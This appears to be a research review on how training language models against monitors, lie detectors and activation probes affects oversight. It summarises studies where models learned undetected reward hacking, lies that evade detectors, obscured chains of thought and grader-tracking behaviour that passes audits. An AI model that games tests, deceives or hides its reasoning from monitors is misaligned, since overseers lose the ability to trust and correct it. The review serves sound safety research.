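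The word "degrades" in the title is a little strong, because monitorability was already low and stayed low as the bad behaviour spread. The monitor may have little to find, because a model can get any of the three tasks wrong without much planning. For example, it can write too many words without first reasoning about it. On the coding task, detection was better in runs where the reasoning included a draft of the solution. Contradictory instructions don't seem to be the main cause, because removing the word limit from the prompt changed the other summary measure only from 0.21 to 0.19.

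An experiment on training against a monitor needs a comparison run with the same B and no S. Baker and colleagues included one, and in that run the monitor came to catch nearly all the cheating, so the penalty probably caused the loss in their case.

### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI studied a lie detector that affects training through human labels. They simulated labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. The detector was a probe fitted to 5% of the examples.

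True answers earned a reward of 1, lies that the detector missed earned 2, and lies that it caught earned −1. The simulated labellers chose between answers with probabilities based on these rewards. By the paper's formula, they preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives the figure for caught lies as about 5%.

These rewards never make honesty the best policy, because a missed lie pays more than the truth however good the detector is. But suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share t of lies. Its average reward is

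(1 − t) × 2 + t × (−1) = 2 − 3t

This is below 1, the reward for telling the truth, whenever t is more than a third. With a detector better than that, lying is rewarded more than honesty only if training finds lies that the detector tends to miss. The experiments show how readily training finds such lies.

How often models lied after training against a lie detector depended on the training method. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt from the current model and reinforces the better ones. Models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and were mostly honest when it caught more than about 80%. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't generate its own answers during training. Under DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector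 caught fewer lies, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught in labelling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The first row matters because a rate just under 25% would be no better than the original model's. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

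A penalty on KL divergence from an honest starting model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO with a weak penalty produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a stronger penalty reduced that rate towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less, and it made no significant difference to DPO. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models now tend to use weak KL penalties, so this protection may not be available in practice.

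The paper attributes the success of sensitive detectors partly to the rarity of undetected lies in the training data. The reward model used in GRPO had to learn from the labels which lies the detector missed, and a detector that catches 95% of lies misses only one in twenty. To test this explanation, the researchers gave another reward model the exact rewards. Models trained with that reward model became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same test. More accurate information about the detector's mistakes therefore led to more lying.

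Larger models' behavior is hard to predict. They may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, which would raise the required sensitivity. But detectors also improve with scale, with AUROC rising from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. The researchers found no clear trend in deception across the three model sizes they fully trained, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters.

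Penalising false alarms may also backfire. One version of the scheme saved on review by marking down every answer that triggered the detector, even if it was true. The results were similar for detectors that caught up to 90% of lies, but in preliminary runs deception rose again with detectors that caught more, which often raised false alarms. The researchers suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector.

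In the 57% run, nearly every answer passed the detector, so a passing answer had only about a 7% chance of being honest. Many of the lies still had detector scores well above those of typical truthful answers, so a stricter pass mark would have caught some of them, but with more false alarms. In the 95% run, a passing answer had at least a 92% chance of being honest, almost entirely because the model rarely lied. The detector may have been no better at catching the lies that were left.

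Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the activations of the original model as it processed an answer, so training could change the answers but not the detector's response to a given answer. Training can change that response when a probe reads the trained model's own activations, so the result is limited evidence about such probes.

A later FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, comes closer to that situation. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the study trained coding models that could earn reward by hard-coding test cases, with a penalty from deception probes developed on other material. Some models continued to cheat undetected, but training produced honest models when the KL penalty and the probe penalty were both large enough. A heavier probe penalty can therefore help, even though it also increases the pressure to evade the probe.

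### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Another approach is to reward reasoning for being informative, without using a monitor at all. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample n pairs of reasoning z and output o for each prompt x. The reward for pair i is

(1/length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n pieces of reasoning]

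If the output is equally likely after any of the n pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero. If the output is likely only after the reasoning that produced it, the bracket approaches log n, which is about 2.1 for eight samples. On average, the bracket estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will do.

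They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of each group, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change. Without this limit, a model could raise its score by giving familiar words private meanings that a monitor wouldn't know.

In their most relevant test, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning, so this oversight signal had already failed when they applied the new objective. A "hack" here is code that passes the visible tests but fails held-out ones. The last column is calculated from the averages in the other columns.

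| Training after the monitor had failed | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks the monitor flagged | Non-hacks it flagged | Unflagged solutions that are not hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Full method | 27% | 49% | 37% | 3.9% | 81% |
| Without the cap | 26% | 34% | 48% | 14% | 83% |
| Without the cap on rewards being the issue, but no limit on output changes | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 94% |
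| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64% | 27% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 36% |

The fourth row keeps the cap on rewards and drops only the limit on how far outputs can change.

Before the extra training, the monitor flagged hacks less often than other solutions, so a flag was, if anything, evidence that a solution wasn't a hack. After the full method, it flagged hacks nearly ten times as often as non-hacks, though it still missed most hacks. The odds that an unflagged solution wasn't a hack rose about 27-fold. The fall in hacking accounts for a factor of 17, and the monitor's better accuracy for a factor of only 1.6.

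Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways this kind of training can work. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing. In "replacement", both its reasoning and its behaviour change. When they combined reasoning from one model with code-writing from the other, using the starting and trained models, they found that the starting model already wrote correct code when given suitable reasoning. Training mostly made that reasoning more common, so replacement explains most of the gain in correct solutions.

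Longer reasoning doesn't explain the result, because a reward for length alone left the monitor nearly useless. Less hacking is also not always an improvement. Without the limit on output changes, hacks fell to 11%, but more than two-thirds of the solutions were neither hacks nor correct.

The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects by training on documents that described such denials and the monitoring of them. After the method was applied, the model denied the defect in 25% of cases that had one, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials, up from 40%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% to 2% of cases with a defect.

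The method's gains were smaller when a reward for brevity had caused the loss in monitorability. On three sets of exam-style questions, it recovered between 24% and 56% of the average loss while keeping most of the reduction in length. These figures appear to conflict with the abstract's statement that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss.

On models with no induced fault, the clearest evidence comes from SORRY-Bench, a set of potentially harmful requests. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, rose from 64.5% to 69.8%. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed (22% before and 23% after), so a shift in the base rate can't explain the improvement. The gain is modest, but it suggests that training can make safe and unsafe cases easier to tell apart. It isn't yet clear how well such gains survive further training or a model that is actively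 trying to evade a monitor.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy makes a faulty reward easier to discover but doesn't fix it. They had a language model infer from a first training run what was being rewarded, and put that description in the prompt for half of the attempts in a second run. The models learned to mention the reward in their reasoning even without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, while the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 87% to 79%. The monitor also raised more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the task of comparing two answers.

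### What came more easily than honest work

In these experiments too, training seems to have taught the models whatever raised the score most easily, which was sometimes honest work and sometimes undetected misbehaviour. This rule explains almost nothing without independent evidence of which behaviour was easier to learn, because one can always say that whatever the model learned was easier.

| Experiment | What came more easily | Evidence apart from the outcome |
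|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Undetected cheating | The monitor couldn't see the agent's actions |
| GRPO with a 57% lie detector | Undetected lies | 43% of the lies in the data earned the highest reward |
| GRPO with a 95% lie detector | Honest answers | Only 5% of the lies did, so the reward model had few examples to learn from |
| Anwar and colleagues, after monitor pressure | Correct code with informative reasoning | The starting model already wrote correct code after suitable reasoning |
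| Yan and Hewitt's second run | Misbehaviour in the open | The reward still paid for it and nothing penalised mentioning it |

Cundy and Gleave provide the best evidence because they deliberately changed two factors expected to affect deception. A stronger KL penalty reduced the net reward for lying, and exact rewards made it easier for the model to find lies that go unnoticed. As expected, deception fell in the first case and rose in the second. The comparison between GRPO and DPO is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in more than whether the model tries out its own answers.

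Yan and Hewitt's result also shows that a model can misbehave openly if nothing penalises disclosure. The monitor remains useful in that case, but the misbehaviour continues. Penalising what the monitor finds would remove this option, leaving honest work and hidden misbehaviour. A developer who wants to add such a penalty should first check how often the current model produces honest work that scores well, since Anwar and colleagues could increase correct solutions mainly because the model could already produce them.

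Within the same training run, an agent may also find it easiest to write correct code for simple problems and to cheat on hard ones. The average effect of S would then depend on the mix of problems, and a monitor that seemed to make the agent more honest on easy problems could fail to do so on harder ones. None of these studies reports results by difficulty, so this is a conjecture.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

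AI companies have also accidentally applied training pressure to models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found a similar error in the training of several of its models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reports no clear reduction in monitorability but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

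An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. If the graders largely ignored the reasoning, a model had little to gain by changing it. The reviewer says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

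The training could still have suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so this would happen in about 15 of every million attempts (the review's figure is ten times too high). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would reliably detect such a small effect, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed statements of this general kind.

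Whether so little pressure could matter depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI hasn't published. The company ran experiments with larger numbers of graded samples, and in all but one case the grading didn't change the features of the reasoning they tested. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those features, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that rare admissions could respond to training at a different rate.

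If monitorability fell later, it would be hard to tell whether a grading error was the cause. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Such a fall could also come from faulty rewards on outputs, which Yan and Hewitt found can go with low detection, or from greater capability, since more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Separating these causes requires a second training run that differs only in whether the grader sees the reasoning. OpenAI did such a rerun for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but didn't do one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

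## Whether a check left out of training stays informative

The monitors and lie detectors in those experiments influenced the training reward, so it isn't surprising that some stopped working. A developer who keeps a check (H) out of the reward hopes it will keep working whatever happens to the training signal (S). In 2026, the AI safety group Aether Research tested this by training one model a few dozen times, penalising it on one check or none each time, and scoring the results with all the checks.

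### Six checks on one coding model

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the task was a set of short programming problems with a deliberate flaw. A public test alone decided the task reward, so code that returned the expected answer without computing it would pass. Such a solution is a "hack" here. Apart from a small penalty for length, the reward was

task reward − λ × suspicion

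where the task reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, suspicion is the check's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Many runs used a λ of 1. Others used 0.5, or raised λ from 0 to 1 during the run.

In runs where the model stayed honest, its task score levelled off at about 60%, so an honest attempt that raised no suspicion got an average reward of about 0.6. A hack got 1 − λ × suspicion, which exceeded that average only if suspicion was below 0.4 at a λ of 1, or below 0.8 at a λ of 0.5. On problems the model couldn't solve, an honest attempt got no reward, so the incentive to hack was stronger.

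Four of the six checks were language-model monitors. The weak monitor, Claude Haiku 3, had an AUROC of about 0.90 on example solutions, and the strong one, DeepSeek-chat, had about 0.99. Aether used two versions of each, one that read only the model's output and one that also read its reasoning. The other two checks were probes, one fitted to hacks on the same problems and the other to deception in other material.

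Like Cundy and Gleave's detector, both probes read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text. The experiments therefore can't show whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would drift.

### When a new threshold is enough

Aether calls a check "evaded" if its average score for hacks falls, and "degraded" if it gets worse at separating hacks from honest solutions, as measured by d-prime. A check can be evaded without being degraded, in which case developers can repair it.

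Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores average 0.6 for hacks and 0.4 for honest solutions, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. D-prime is 2, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 84% of hacks while wrongly flagging 16% of honest solutions. If training lowers both averages by 0.2, d-prime is still 2, but the old threshold catches only 16% of hacks. Moving the threshold to 0.3 restores both original rates. But if training lowers only the average for hacks, from 0.6 to 0.4, the two sets of scores overlap completely and no threshold can separate them.

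To set the new threshold, a developer needs some labelled solutions from the trained model. Without labels, the developer can still send the most suspicious 5% of solutions to a human reviewer, which requires only that the scores rank solutions correctly. But the developer can't use the average score to judge whether hacking has declined. In the first case above, the average score falls by 0.2 even though the model hacks as often as before.

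### What training did to the other checks

Most of the checks lost a little d-prime during training even without a penalty. Aether thinks this happened because the model's solutions changed as it learned to hack. To isolate the effect of the penalty, Aether subtracted the drop in d-prime in these control runs from the drop in the runs with a penalty.

| Check penalised in training | Held-out checks | D-prime relative to the control |
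|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | Most of the others | Higher |
| Weak monitor | Probes | Lower |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors | Much lower |

Training against a probe may even have damaged the monitors more than it damaged the other probe, but the error bars are too wide to be sure.

The improvement in the first row may be partly an artefact of subtracting the control's change. Checks may degrade in the control because the model hacks more, and a strong monitor may prevent some of that loss by keeping hacking rare. A check that lost 0.1 in the run with a strong monitor and 0.3 in the control would show a gain of 0.2 even though it got worse.

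The averages also include only runs in which hacks exceeded 10% of solutions at some point. This filter is reasonable because measuring d-prime requires some hacks, but it excludes runs in which the penalty kept hacking rare. The results therefore apply to held-out checks when oversight has at least partly failed, which is when developers need those checks most, and not to the average training run.

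The strong monitor was very hard to evade, and the model started hacking against it only when the penalty was very low. Joshua Clymer, who proposed one of the projects behind this research, has suggested why strong monitors might resist training. If a few training steps can reduce a monitor's accuracy only slightly, the first steps towards undetected hacking will add more in penalties than they gain in reward, so training will reverse them before the model learns to hack undetected. This is plausible, but Aether's experiments don't test it directly.

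Aether also estimated how much suspicion of hacks fell on each held-out check for each unit it fell on the penalised check. When the penalised check was the strong monitor, suspicion fell at least as much on the weak monitors. When it was a weak monitor, suspicion fell by a similar amount on that monitor's other version and by much less on the remaining checks. The estimates for the strong monitor rely on extrapolation, because the hacks that got past it mostly scored 0.9 where others scored 1.0. That difference is far smaller than the drops a model would need to evade all six checks.

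These links were generally stronger for average suspicion than for d-prime. If that holds up, held-out checks will more often need a new threshold than stop working.

Some checks stopped working in one run, where Aether penalised suspicion from the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The d-prime of the weak monitors and both probes fell to about zero, so their scores no longer distinguished hacks from other solutions. The strong monitor that read the same material fell from a d-prime of 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

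The checks failed in different ways. The weak monitor stopped flagging hacks, while the probes began scoring nearly everything as suspicious. The strong monitor still flagged the hacks, but it began to flag honest solutions too, probably because the model now wrote about them in much the same way as its hacks.

If the strong monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width, then by the end of the run it would still be of some use for clearing solutions but of almost no use for identifying hacks. A threshold that catches 90% of hacks would wrongly flag 0.7% of honest solutions at the start of the run and 51% at the end. A flag would multiply the odds that a solution is a hack by about 130 at the start and by less than 2 at the end. A pass would multiply the odds that a solution is honest by about 10 at the start and 5 at the end.

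These results come from one starting model on one kind of task, often with only a few runs per condition. Aether advises against trusting any single number, and it can't explain why some penalised checks lost less d-prime than the held-out ones. Before running the experiments, its researchers couldn't have predicted whether training against monitors would help or harm the probes, or whether training against probes would help or harm the monitors. They advise developers who rely on a held-out check to have some evidence or theory that it will stay informative after the particular training they use.

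### Penalising the output and changing the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is a natural check to leave out of training. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that developers could train against monitors that see only a model's outputs, leaving its reasoning available for inspection. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that training against such monitors can still obscure the reasoning.

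The leak is visible in the usual training update. Let z be the reasoning in one attempt, o the output, R the task reward and C the penalty on the output. The basic update changes the weights in the direction

(R − C) × ∇log p(z) + (R − C) × ∇log p(o | z)

where each ∇log p is the change in the weights that would make that piece of text more likely. The penalty depends only on the output, but it also multiplies the term for the reasoning. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning tends to come before clean-looking outputs. The researchers call this conditional spillover. They call the other route parametric spillover. The same weights write both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to produce clean-looking outputs may start to produce clean-looking reasoning as well.

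Each route has its own remedy. "Reward targeting" removes C from the first term, so the penalty no longer affects the reasoning directly. "Mind and face" uses two models with no shared weights, one to write the reasoning and the other the output.

The researchers tried both remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs of each condition. In each setting, they also applied the output penalty's test to the reasoning, but never trained on that score.

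| Setting | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in a computer terminal (Qwen3-8B) | Mentions of reading the answer from the checking program | Fewer mentions, though nearly all answers were still correct | No spillover, high reward |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
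| Questions with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions about as common as without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning they improve monitorability or task performance without worsening the other. This is true in two settings, but not in the one with hints. There, either remedy alone preserved the mentions but lowered the reward, and using both nearly eliminated it.

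The polynomial setting is also weak evidence that the check lost validity. A reader pointed out that the "bad" behaviour there is writing the expanded derivative, so if the reasoning doesn't contain it, the behaviour hasn't occurred and the check has missed nothing. One of the researchers agreed that the setting shows a large change in how the model reasons rather than concealment. In the other two settings, the researchers randomised the answers, so a model that was nearly always right must have used the shortcut, even if its reasoning didn't mention it.

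That design makes the loss of detection clear, but it leaves almost no honest successes for comparison. So the experiments measure the share of bad cases the check catches, but can't show whether its ability to tell good cases from bad has changed. A check that only returns yes or no also has no threshold to reset.

The researchers conclude that training on outputs generally causes spillover, but their results don't establish this for ordinary training, because they come from three small models, each penalized for something it had to do to succeed. The results also don't conflict with earlier findings that reasoning stays informative when a model can't do the task without writing it down, because in all three settings the model could leave the penalized behavior out of its reasoning and still succeed.

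### A probe that improved

Training can also make a check better. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, an arithmetic game where the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. An exact checker supplied the reward, without any monitor or probe. After 100 training steps, the success rate rose from 29% to 54%.

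Before training, a probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.912. The same probe scored 0.953 on the trained model, and a new probe fitted to the trained model scored 0.982.

| Probe | Model it reads | AUROC | Equivalent d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before training | Before training | 0.912 | 1.9 |
| Fitted before training | After training | 0.953 | 2.4 |
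| Fitted after training | After training | 0.982 | 3.0 |

The middle row gives the result for an unchanged check. Its d-prime improved, but by less than half of the total gain. The rest came from refitting the check, which requires fresh labels.

The refitted probes also did better within single problems, where the average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.927, so an easier mix of problems doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But one probe, which read the model's activations at expressions of confidence such as "this works", fell from 0.887 to 0.852, even though the researchers refitted it too. A developer who had held out that probe would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the same training run.

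Countdown's base objective (B) was the goal itself, because the checker accepted only correct equations, whereas Aether's B rewarded hacks. This difference may matter a lot. Neither the Stanford run nor Aether's control penalised the model on any oversight signal, yet the main Stanford probe improved and most of Aether's checks got slightly worse. This fits the idea that B alone can determine whether a check stays informative, but that's only a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and kinds of probe.

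While the probe was held out of training, it estimated the model's overall accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points. Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the reward. When they started from the trained model, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the exact checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. When they started from the untrained model, the checker's score fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

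The cause was a nuisance of the kind discussed earlier. Correct solutions tended to use a particular style of structured reasoning, and the probe had partly learned to detect that style. Among outputs from ordinary training, a count of stylistic markers correlated 0.32 with correctness. When the untrained model was instead trained on the probe for 100 steps, every output had the style, and the correlation was 0.03.

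### Shared features and shared weights

A held-out check's results can change because the check responds to the same features of the text as the training signal. In Aether's runs, evasion of one version of a weak monitor carried over to another version of it. A probe and a monitor work differently, but they aren't independent checks if they respond to the same wording. Aether's probes read text through a frozen model, so any drop in their performance must also have come from changes in the text.

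Conditional spillover is a closely related effect. The output monitor and the reasoning check read different text, but the reasoning helps cause the output, so selecting for clean outputs also selects for reasoning that tends to produce them. Having separate models write the reasoning and the output doesn't prevent this.

Training can also affect a held-out check through shared weights. Parametric spillover is one example, and drift in a probe on the trained model's own activations is another. The Stanford result shows that this drift can improve the probe. A developer can detect this kind of effect by running the original and trained models on identical text and comparing the probe's scores. If the scores differ, the model's internal representation has changed.

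The Stanford study has a little evidence on how far such changes spread. Before the model was trained on the probe, pushing its activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than pushing them in a random direction. Pushing along another direction that also predicted correctness, but was nearly perpendicular to the first, still had no effect. This may mean that optimising one probe leaves an unrelated one alone, but each comparison used only about 100 attempts, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

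### Models that track their graders

A check that shares no obvious features or weights with the training signal can still lose its value if the model has learned to work out what graders want and provide it. According to the behavioural selection model introduced earlier, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behaviour, which could include trying to please the grader.

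How fast a pattern spreads depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict this. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains log-weight equal to

κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the other attempts at the same problem, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above those without it, Ā is g(1 − π), because a common behaviour also raises the average it is compared with. For the same g, a behaviour present in half of all attempts therefore grows about 25 times as fast as one present in 1%. The report found that combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward predicted its course better than the starting frequency alone.

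Under the behavioural selection model, several kinds of motive can earn equally high reward. An AI might have a separate habit for each kind of training problem, or a single general aim of scoring well. Habits learned under the training signal S may not apply to an unfamiliar check, so the held-out check H should stay informative to the extent that it differs from S. If the AI aims to score well, that difference matters much less, and H's usefulness depends on whether the AI can tell that it is being graded and on what the grader rewards.

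*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) studies this tendency. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. If a model refrains from hard-coding because a grader would probably catch it, the model is seeking reward without hacking. It rightly passes an audit on that task, but the pass is little evidence of what it would do with no grader around.

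Behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking when graders and developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the developers. The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

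They then applied it to an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task |
|---|---|---|
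| Early | 24% | 40% |
| Late | 9% | 87% |

Suppose an auditor tested both checkpoints in a setting where the model believed that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint would look more honest than the early one, breaking 9% of its promises compared with 24%. But in settings where the model believed that the grader rewards finished tasks, the late checkpoint would be much less honest than the early one. The audit would rank the checkpoints in the wrong order for those settings, even though nobody had trained on the audit. This reading is tentative because the documents also changed what the model believed its developers wanted, and they seem to have made honesty more prominent in general.

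The late checkpoint also sided with the grader more often on neutral choices across 14 coding evaluations, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A monitor for explicit talk about graders would probably have missed the change in o3. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, reasoning about graders appeared in 30% to 32% of transcripts from both checkpoints. Internal checks may be more promising. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where none of the model's text mentioned a grader.

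It is unclear how common the tendency is. vigji didn't find the effect in Olmo 3. The o3 checkpoints hadn't received the safety training that a released model would get. However, Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would remove the tendency, because training rewards the same behaviour equally whatever the motive.

There are theoretical reasons to expect more reasoning about the grader when training is more varied. In the toy model mentioned earlier, this reasoning competes with problem-specific skills, which have to develop again for each new kind of problem, while reasoning about graders carries over. With enough variety, it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more variety it needs. The trait selection decomposition by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing,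 more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Developers may therefore face a trade-off, because varied training is also a standard remedy for models that learn narrow tricks. It could reduce the damage that narrow habits do to a held-out check while making the model better at recognising that it is being checked.

### Comparing the results with the predicted signs

The earlier formulas predict how selection on S changes the validity of H, and the same reasoning works for d-prime. Suppose S and H both start with a d-prime of 2, and a developer keeps only the solutions whose suspicion score on S is below the midpoint between the average for hacks and the average for honest solutions. H's d-prime among the kept solutions again depends on how much the two checks share errors.

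| Correlation between the errors of S and H | Change in H's average score for hacks, in standard deviations | D-prime of H after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.76 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.76 | 2.8 |

The first row fits what happened between the two versions of the weak monitor, which share a model and much of their input. It may also help explain why Aether found stronger links for average suspicion than for d-prime. Shared errors also slightly lower H's scores for honest solutions, which partly offsets the effect of its lower hack scores on d-prime.

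The improvement under the strong monitor is harder to explain. Selection alone would produce it only if the strong monitor's errors were negatively correlated with those of most other checks, which seems unlikely for language models reading the same text. The improvement may be an artefact of the subtraction, or the penalty may have improved the honest solutions. Honest solutions that look slightly suspicious also lose reward, so training against an accurate monitor should make honest work look more clearly honest and therefore easier to recognise with other checks.

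Training against a probe departs most clearly from the formulas. The monitors' d-prime fell a lot, though it shouldn't have moved if a probe and a language-model monitor make fairly independent errors, as one might expect. The monitors usually rated hacks as no less suspicious than before, but Aether notes that checks left out of training often became more suspicious of honest solutions. Selection can't have that effect when errors are independent, but training changed the honest solutions as well as the hacks.

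In the run where the strong monitor's AUROC fell to 0.810, the two monitors' errors may have had opposite signs, since the text that lowered the weak monitor's suspicion scores raised the strong monitor's. In the table, opposite errors help H by raising its scores for the hacks that survive. But in this run the strong monitor's scores for hacks were probably already near the top of the scale, so only its scores for honest solutions had room to rise, which narrowed the gap between hacks and honest solutions.

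Before training, a developer could measure how much two checks' errors overlap, which Aether thinks might help predict which checks will degrade together. This measurement would probably have given a correct warning about the two weak monitors but false reassurance about the probes. It would also miss reward-seeking that develops during training. If the trained model recognises both checks as graders, they can end up sharing a large error even if their errors on the original model's work were independent.

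## Reusing a held-out check, and deciding which checks to hold back

Reusing a held-out check (H) can make it less trustworthy, even if developers never put it in the reward. Suppose they train a coding agent, audit it, dislike the result, change the training data and audit the next agent, and do this thirty times. They use the audit score to choose which agent to keep, so that agent may owe part of its good result to luck or to problems the audit misses, even if training hasn't changed how the audit relates to the goal (G).

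### How far choosing can inflate a score

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give an upper limit on the part that comes from luck. They consider an analyst who could report any of m estimates, φ₁ to φₘ. Each estimate has a true value, μ, which is its average over many fresh datasets. The analyst looks at the data, chooses estimate number T and reports it. However the analyst searched, the average error satisfies

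|E(φ_T − μ_T)| ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; φ))

Here σ is the size of the random error in each estimate, which for normal errors is the standard error. I(T; φ), which Russo and Zou call information usage, is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, measured with natural logarithms.

The square root has the same origin as the KL penalty incurred by raising a light-tailed reward. Learning that the analyst chose estimate i changes its expected score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, shifting the average score by b requires a KL divergence of at least b²/2σ². The average of these divergences over the possible choices can't exceed the mutual information, and rearranging gives the bound.

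For the coding agent, the estimates are the audit scores of the variants the developers might keep. If they pick a variant before seeing any scores, their choice carries no information about the scores, and the bias is zero. The same holds if they choose with one set of test cases and report the result on another. If they instead keep the top scorer among 100 equally good variants, the choice carries log 100, or about 4.6, units of information. For an agent that passes half of 625 test cases, the standard error is 0.02. The winner's score can then be up to 0.06 too high on average, and it is 0.05 too high on average if the errors are normal and independent.

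| Variants compared | Upper limit on the bias | Bias if all variants are equally good | Bias if true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.034 |

The last column is smaller because luck has less influence on which variant wins when the variants really differ in quality. With 100 variants, the winner is truly better than the average variant by 0.09, so picking it was still a good decision.

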